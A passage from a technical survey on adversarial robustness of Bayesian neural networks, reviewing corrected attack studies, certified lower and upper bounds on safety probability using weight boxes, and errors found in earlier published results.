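Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, inspected the published code and found that the attack software applied the softmax function to the BNN's outputs, which were already probabilities. With ten classes, this second softmax turns a probability of 1 into $e/(e+9)\approx0.23$, which weakens the attack. They also found that very large scores inside the networks caused numerical overflow, so many gradients came out as exactly zero.

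The remaining fault was to average the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. If $p_i$ is the probability that sampled network $i$ gives the right class and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\nabla(-\log \bar p)=\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla(-\log p_i).$$

The correct gradient gives most weight to the networks that still favour the right class, whereas a plain average weights them the same as networks that are already wrong.

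With the bugs fixed, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.19% for the HMC network and 0.07% for the VI network, compared with the 97% and 93.8% reported in 2020. This comparison overstates the effect of the bugs, because Feng and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.3$ and the 2020 attacks used $\varepsilon=0.1$. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, both groups used $\varepsilon=0.1$, but they attacked different networks. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy for HMC under PGD, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% on a network they had trained themselves. The larger radius therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop on MNIST.

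Their own tests covered four inference methods, including function-space VI, a newer variant that fits the distribution of the network's outputs. They attacked with 40 PGD steps, using 10 posterior samples per step, and averaged 100 samples for the final prediction. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly under attack. The networks are small convolutional ones, except for the larger ResNet-18 used on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

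| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57 | 6.73 | not tested |
| MCD | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| VI | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Function-space VI | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

The MNIST networks all had accuracy above 99% without an attack. At smaller attack radii, the results depended heavily on random seeds and training settings, but the BNNs still had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. Feng and colleagues could run HMC only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so how larger HMC networks would perform remains an open question. They dispute that the theory explains anything about the networks people train, but not that it holds in the infinite limit.

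These attacks target the averaged decision, so they test decision robustness directly. They can also give an upper bound on the robustness of the sampled networks. If an attack lowers the average probability of the right class to 0.02 at an input, at most 4% of the networks can still give that class a probability above one half there. The re-examination did not include the 2019 experiments. Those attacked one network at a time, so the averaging fault could not have affected them, but a double softmax or an overflow could have made their robustness figures even more optimistic.

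Cardelli and colleagues had also suggested that HMC's uncertainty might flag adversarial inputs. Feng and colleagues tested this kind of defence with an attack that first causes an error and then lowers the uncertainty. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% and random rejection 50%. On MNIST, HMC scored 60% and the other methods between 17% and 28%. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41%, which is worse than random rejection.

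### Attack studies since 2025

Weak attacks can still make BNNs look robust. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a BNN was more accurate on MNIST than its competitors under small FGSM perturbations, but its accuracy dropped sharply as $\varepsilon$ rose towards 0.05.

Newer attacks can manipulate a BNN's uncertainty as well as its prediction. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) designed attacks that need only samples from the predictive distribution. They trained a small BNN on MNIST with VI and checked whether its uncertainty could distinguish digits from pictures of letters. An attack of total Euclidean size 0.5, or less than 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels, nearly erased the difference in uncertainty. In another test, they used a variant of HMC to sample the posterior of a BNN with three hidden neurons that predicted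 wine quality. Slightly altering the measurements raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. Attackers who had the training data but didn't know the network's architecture shifted the wine's estimated market value almost as well as attackers with full knowledge of the model.

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (October 2025), the same team of Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua start from the view that inherent robustness is "not guaranteed" and model the adversary explicitly. They treat the attack as a random process that alters the input, and average over the possible alterations either when training the BNN or when it receives a suspicious input.

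## Bounds that hold with certainty and what they cost

An attack can show that a BNN is vulnerable but not that it is robust, and an estimate from a sample of networks always has some chance of being misleading. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues proposed a way to prove a lower limit on $P_{\text{safe}}$ without sampling error. They check whole ranges of weights, each containing infinitely many networks, instead of checking networks one by one.

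### Boxes of safe weights

Let $H$ be the set of all weight vectors that give a safe network:

$$H=\{w:\ f^w(x)\in S\ \text{ for every } x\in T\}.$$

$P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that the posterior assigns to $H$. Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a realistic network, but any part of it gives a lower bound. If $R_1,\dots,R_M$ are parts of $H$ that don't overlap, then

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}P(R_i).$$

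Wicker and colleagues use *weight boxes*, in which each weight lies in its own interval. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight move up or down by a chosen margin, such as three standard deviations.
3. Compute limits on the output that hold for every input in $T$ and every weight vector in the box.
4. Keep the box if everything within those limits lies in $S$, and discard it otherwise.
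5. After many draws, add up the posterior mass of the boxes kept.

Random sampling only decides where to look for safe weights. An unlucky draw can make the bound low but can't make it false.

Step 3 uses *interval bound propagation*, which carries an interval for each neuron through the network. Verifiers for ordinary networks do this with fixed weights, but here the weights vary too. Suppose a neuron has inputs $z_1\in[0.4,0.6]$ and $z_2\in[0.2,0.5]$, weights $w_1\in[1,2]$ and $w_2\in[-1,0.5]$, and a bias between −0.1 and 0.1. The product of two intervals takes its smallest and largest values at the corners, so it is enough to multiply the endpoints:

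$$w_1z_1\in[0.4,\,1.2],\qquad w_2z_2\in[-0.5,\,0.25].$$

Adding the bias puts the sum between −0.2 and 1.55. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, as many do, its output lies between 0 and 1.55, and this interval becomes an input to the next layer. With the weights and bias fixed at their midpoints, the sum would range from 0.475 to 0.85. Letting them vary makes this range almost five times as wide.

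The intervals also don't capture dependencies between neurons. If two neurons always output the same value in $[0,1]$ and a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$. The bounds get looser with each layer, which can lead the algorithm to reject a safe box, though never to accept an unsafe one. *Linear bound propagation* keeps some of the dependencies by using bounds that are linear functions of the inputs and weights. It usually gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

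For a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight:

$$P(R)=\prod_{j=1}^{n_w}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{s_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{s_j}\right)\right].$$

Here $[l_j,u_j]$ is the interval for weight $j$, $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are its posterior mean and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If boxes overlap, adding their masses counts some weight vectors twice. Subtracting the mass of every pairwise overlap, which is itself a box, restores a valid lower bound.

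### Why the number of weights matters

The product of many factors slightly below 1 can be extremely small. The table shows how much of the posterior lies in a box centred on the mean, the best position for a single box.

| Margin in standard deviations | 1,000 weights | 1 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | about $10^{-1174}$ |
| 4 | 94% | about $10^{-28}$ |
| 5 | 99.94% | 56% |
| 6 | 99.9998% | 99.8% |

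A box around a sampled weight vector usually contains much less posterior mass than a box of the same width around the mean, because some of the sampled weights lie far from their means. Widening the box captures more mass, but it also widens every interval in the network, so the box is more likely to fail the robustness check.

Adding more boxes of the same size hardly helps. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the number needed to cover the posterior grows exponentially with the number of weights. With a margin of three standard deviations, it is at least 15 for 1,000 weights and more than 500 billion for 10,000. Wicker and colleagues' 2023 preprint states that the number of samples has to grow only quadratically with the number of hidden neurons, but the product formula rules this out for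 boxes with a fixed margin.

A useful bound for a large network therefore requires a posterior so narrow that moving the weights by even five or six standard deviations hardly changes the output. Batten and colleagues found standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$ in six of the 2020 paper's digit classifiers, which makes such BNNs close to single ordinary networks.

### The 2020 results and their correction

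Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a small regression task and then on a BNN with 512 hidden neurons that advises an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Under two of the four requirements, the network had to give a particular piece of advice throughout a region of inputs, and under the other two it had to avoid one. The reported lower bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ ranged from 0.97 to 0.9999. Linear propagation took about five times as long as interval propagation and raised one of the bounds from 0.970 to 0.987. On MNIST, the average bound for a network with two layers of 512 neurons came within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

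Batten and colleagues later found an error in the code behind these figures. The formula in the paper gets the mass of each box by multiplying across the weights, then adds the masses. The code instead combined the boxes' intervals separately for each weight and then multiplied across the weights.

For example, suppose there are two weights, and one box contains the lower half of each weight's distribution while another contains the upper half. Each box holds a quarter of the posterior, so together they hold one half. But the two intervals for each weight cover its whole distribution, so the code calculates $1\times1=1$, which includes combinations the algorithm never checked, such as a low first weight with a high second one.

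The published figures are therefore overestimates, and the close agreement on MNIST is no longer evidence that the bound is tight. Batten and colleagues recomputed the MNIST bounds but not those for collision avoidance.

Two further methods improve the search. *Pure iterative expansion* (PIE) starts with a small box and enlarges it until the check fails, so each image gets boxes of a suitable size. *Gradient-guided iterative expansion* (GIE) does the same but stretches the box further in directions that should move the output away from the boundary of $S$. Both methods provably do at least as well as boxes of the initial size when they start from the same sampled weights. The table gives the average certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ on MNIST, in percent, with the same number of propagation runs for each method.

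| Hidden layers | ε | Fixed-size boxes, corrected | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On some images, the shape of the box greatly affects the bound. For one CIFAR-10 image, gradient guidance raised it from 36.5% to 97.8%. The average for that network was 35.6%, but the paper's table lists its $\varepsilon$ as 0, so that average applies to unaltered images.

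### Upper bounds and decisions

The 2023 preprint added upper bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$. A box is unsafe if there is one input that every network in the box gets wrong. To find such an input, the algorithm attacks the sampled network at the centre of the box. It then propagates the resulting input through the network together with the whole weight box. This proves the entire box unsafe if every possible output lies outside $S$, and the box's mass can then be subtracted from 1.

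Boxes can also prove decision robustness. For class $c$ and disjoint boxes $J_i$, safe or not,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma_c(f^w(x))\big]\ \ge\ \sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x'\in T,\;w\in J_i}\sigma_c(f^w(x'))\qquad\text{for every }x\in T.$$

The formula assigns class $c$ probability 0 for all weights outside the boxes. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the right class has probability at least 0.8 throughout them, its average probability is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the decision is safe. The upper bound instead assigns probability 1 for the weights outside the boxes, so the gap between the two bounds is at least the posterior mass outside the boxes.

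The largest experiment divided the inputs of a system for horizontal collision avoidance into 1.8 million regions. The system consisted of 40 BNNs, which together gave the correct advice 92% of the time. Wicker and colleagues counted a region as safe if they could prove $P_{\text{safe}}>0.98$ and as unsafe if they could prove $P_{\text{safe}}<0.05$. They reported 74.0% of the regions as safe and 20.6% as unsafe. The computation took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

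These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported settings. Each bound used five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. The networks have about 5,000 parameters according to the preprint, and at that size even a box centred on the mean holds only about $10^{-27}$ of the posterior. The described architecture, with 125 hidden units, implies closer to 1,250 weights, but the box would still hold less than a millionth. Five such boxes can't prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.98 or below 0.05, nor can they produce the average gap of 0.08 that the preprint reports between the upper and lower bounds on decision robustness for VI.

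The preprint's appendices do not explain the discrepancy. The version that Wicker and colleagues published in 2024 has different experiments and cites Batten and colleagues without mentioning the coding error. The same error would not be enough to explain the discrepancy anyway, because with 1,250 weights, combining five boxes weight by weight would typically give about 0.1. The stated method therefore can't have produced the reported percentages for VI with the stated settings.

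### Training for provable robustness

A network that has learned only to be accurate may be too sensitive for any useful bound. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, therefore changed the likelihood, so that weights gain posterior probability by classifying the training images correctly even under attack. In its simplest form, their *robust likelihood* is

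$$p(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,\sigma_y(f^w(x))+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\sigma_y(f^w(x')).$$

The first term rewards fit to the original inputs, and the second rewards fit under the worst perturbation within distance $\varepsilon$. Interval propagation gives a lower bound on the second term, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is not the posterior for the original likelihood, because the model now includes an adversary.

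With this training, they certified up to 75% of MNIST test images at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and up to 50% of CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon=1/255$. These figures are for the average of a finite number of sampled networks. The largest radius they could certify was twice that with the standard likelihood.

Training for robustness can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 2023 preprint, a convolutional BNN that distinguished two kinds of traffic sign reached 98% accuracy with standard training, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any image they tested. After robust training, its accuracy was about 72%, and they reported certifying 53.8% of 250 images. The discrepancy over margins is even greater for this network. It had 471,000 parameters, so the three boxes, with a margin of three standard deviations, would hold less than $10^{-550}$ of the posterior.

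In the 2024 experiments, the bounds for a three-class traffic-sign network with 96% accuracy were informative only up to about $\varepsilon=0.001$. On chest X-rays, the lower bounds fell sharply as resolution increased but were still informative at 128 by 128 pixels.

Some researchers have extended the approach to control, where a BNN makes repeated predictions and each one affects the next. Wicker and co-workers developed a recursive method that works through the system's possible states to bound the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Lechner and co-workers instead looked for weights that remain safe over an unlimited time and changed the posterior to exclude all others. Their method doesn't support Gaussian posteriors, which give some probability to every weight vector.

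### Bounding outputs instead of weights

Adams and colleagues introduced BNN-DP in 2023. It uses dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into stages, to bound the average output through the values that pass between layers, so it doesn't need to cover the weight space with boxes. According to Wicker and colleagues, this approach makes the bounds more precise, but the method applies only to decision robustness.

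In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared BNN-DP with their own sampling method. For a digit classifier, they bounded the average difference between the highest probability of a wrong class and the probability of the right class. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so bounds that are 2 apart give no information. The BNN-DP bounds were 1.572 apart, which is too wide to give much information about the network, and took 25 seconds to compute. The bounds from the sampling method were 0.1 apart and took four seconds.

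However, BNN-DP's bounds allow for the worst input in $T$, whereas Zhang and colleagues draw inputs at random along with the weights. An adversarial input that random noise almost never produces would therefore hardly affect their result. Their bounds also hold only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, so the "certification" in their title is a statistical guarantee.

Their main contribution is to measure bad outcomes separately from the average, using *conditional value at risk*, the mean over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. On Fashion-MNIST with pixel noise, the average difference was −0.19, which favours the right class, but the average over the worst quarter of cases was 0.89, which favours a wrong one. Smaller shares require more samples. For MNIST at 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.1, the overall average requires 2,520 samples and the worst quarter requires 38,844.

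### Comparing the two guarantees

Suppose a BNN has a million independent Gaussian weights and a true $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.9. With an exact verifier, 292 sampled networks give an estimate within 0.075 of the true value with probability at least 92.5%. The number of samples would be the same for a thousand weights or a billion, although each check takes longer on a larger network. A single box of weights that extends five standard deviations either side of each mean gives a lower bound of at most about 0.56, and only if the verifier proves the whole box safe.

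Sampling also has an advantage when both methods use interval propagation. Narrowing the weight intervals never widens the output intervals, so every network inside a certified box would also pass if checked alone. The share of networks that pass individually is therefore at least as large as the mass of all the certified boxes. Batten and colleagues compared the two using 50 sampled networks per image and found lower certified bounds for most of their BNNs.

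The chance of a wrong estimate is a minor drawback in itself, because checking 1,904 networks instead of 292 would reduce it to one in a billion. A certified bound has no error probability, but its proof covers only the mathematics, not the code, and the faulty code of 2020 produced false bounds without any sampling error.

Boxes work better than sampling when the failure probability must be tiny. If a network has 1,000 independent Gaussian weights and a box reaching seven standard deviations from the mean passes the check, $p$ is at most about 2.6 in a billion. Showing the same by sampling with 95% confidence would require checking more than a billion networks without finding a failure. But the box may well fail the check unless the posterior is narrow or the network is insensitive to its weights.

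Sampling works with any posterior that allows independent draws, but the product formula for the mass of a box requires independent Gaussian weights. For other continuous posteriors, Wicker and colleagues suggested in 2020 estimating the mass of the boxes by Monte Carlo sampling. The boxes would still be provably safe, but the estimate of their total mass would have a sampling error, so the final bound would again be statistical.

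With HMC, the certified methods treat the stored weight vectors as the whole posterior. Each box contains a single weight vector, and its mass is that vector's share of the collection. Proving 450 of 500 equally weighted networks safe guarantees that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.9 for those 500, but doesn't guarantee this for the posterior itself.

Which method takes less computation depends on how many boxes a useful bound requires. Propagating one box takes about as much computation as propagating one network, plus the extra arithmetic for the weight intervals. The 2020 collision-avoidance bounds used between 2,000 and 10,500 sampled boxes and took from 26 seconds to 12 minutes to compute. The 2023 preprint reports about half a second per aircraft region and 25 seconds per MNIST image on a single processor core, but these times are for box counts that seem too small to support its bounds.
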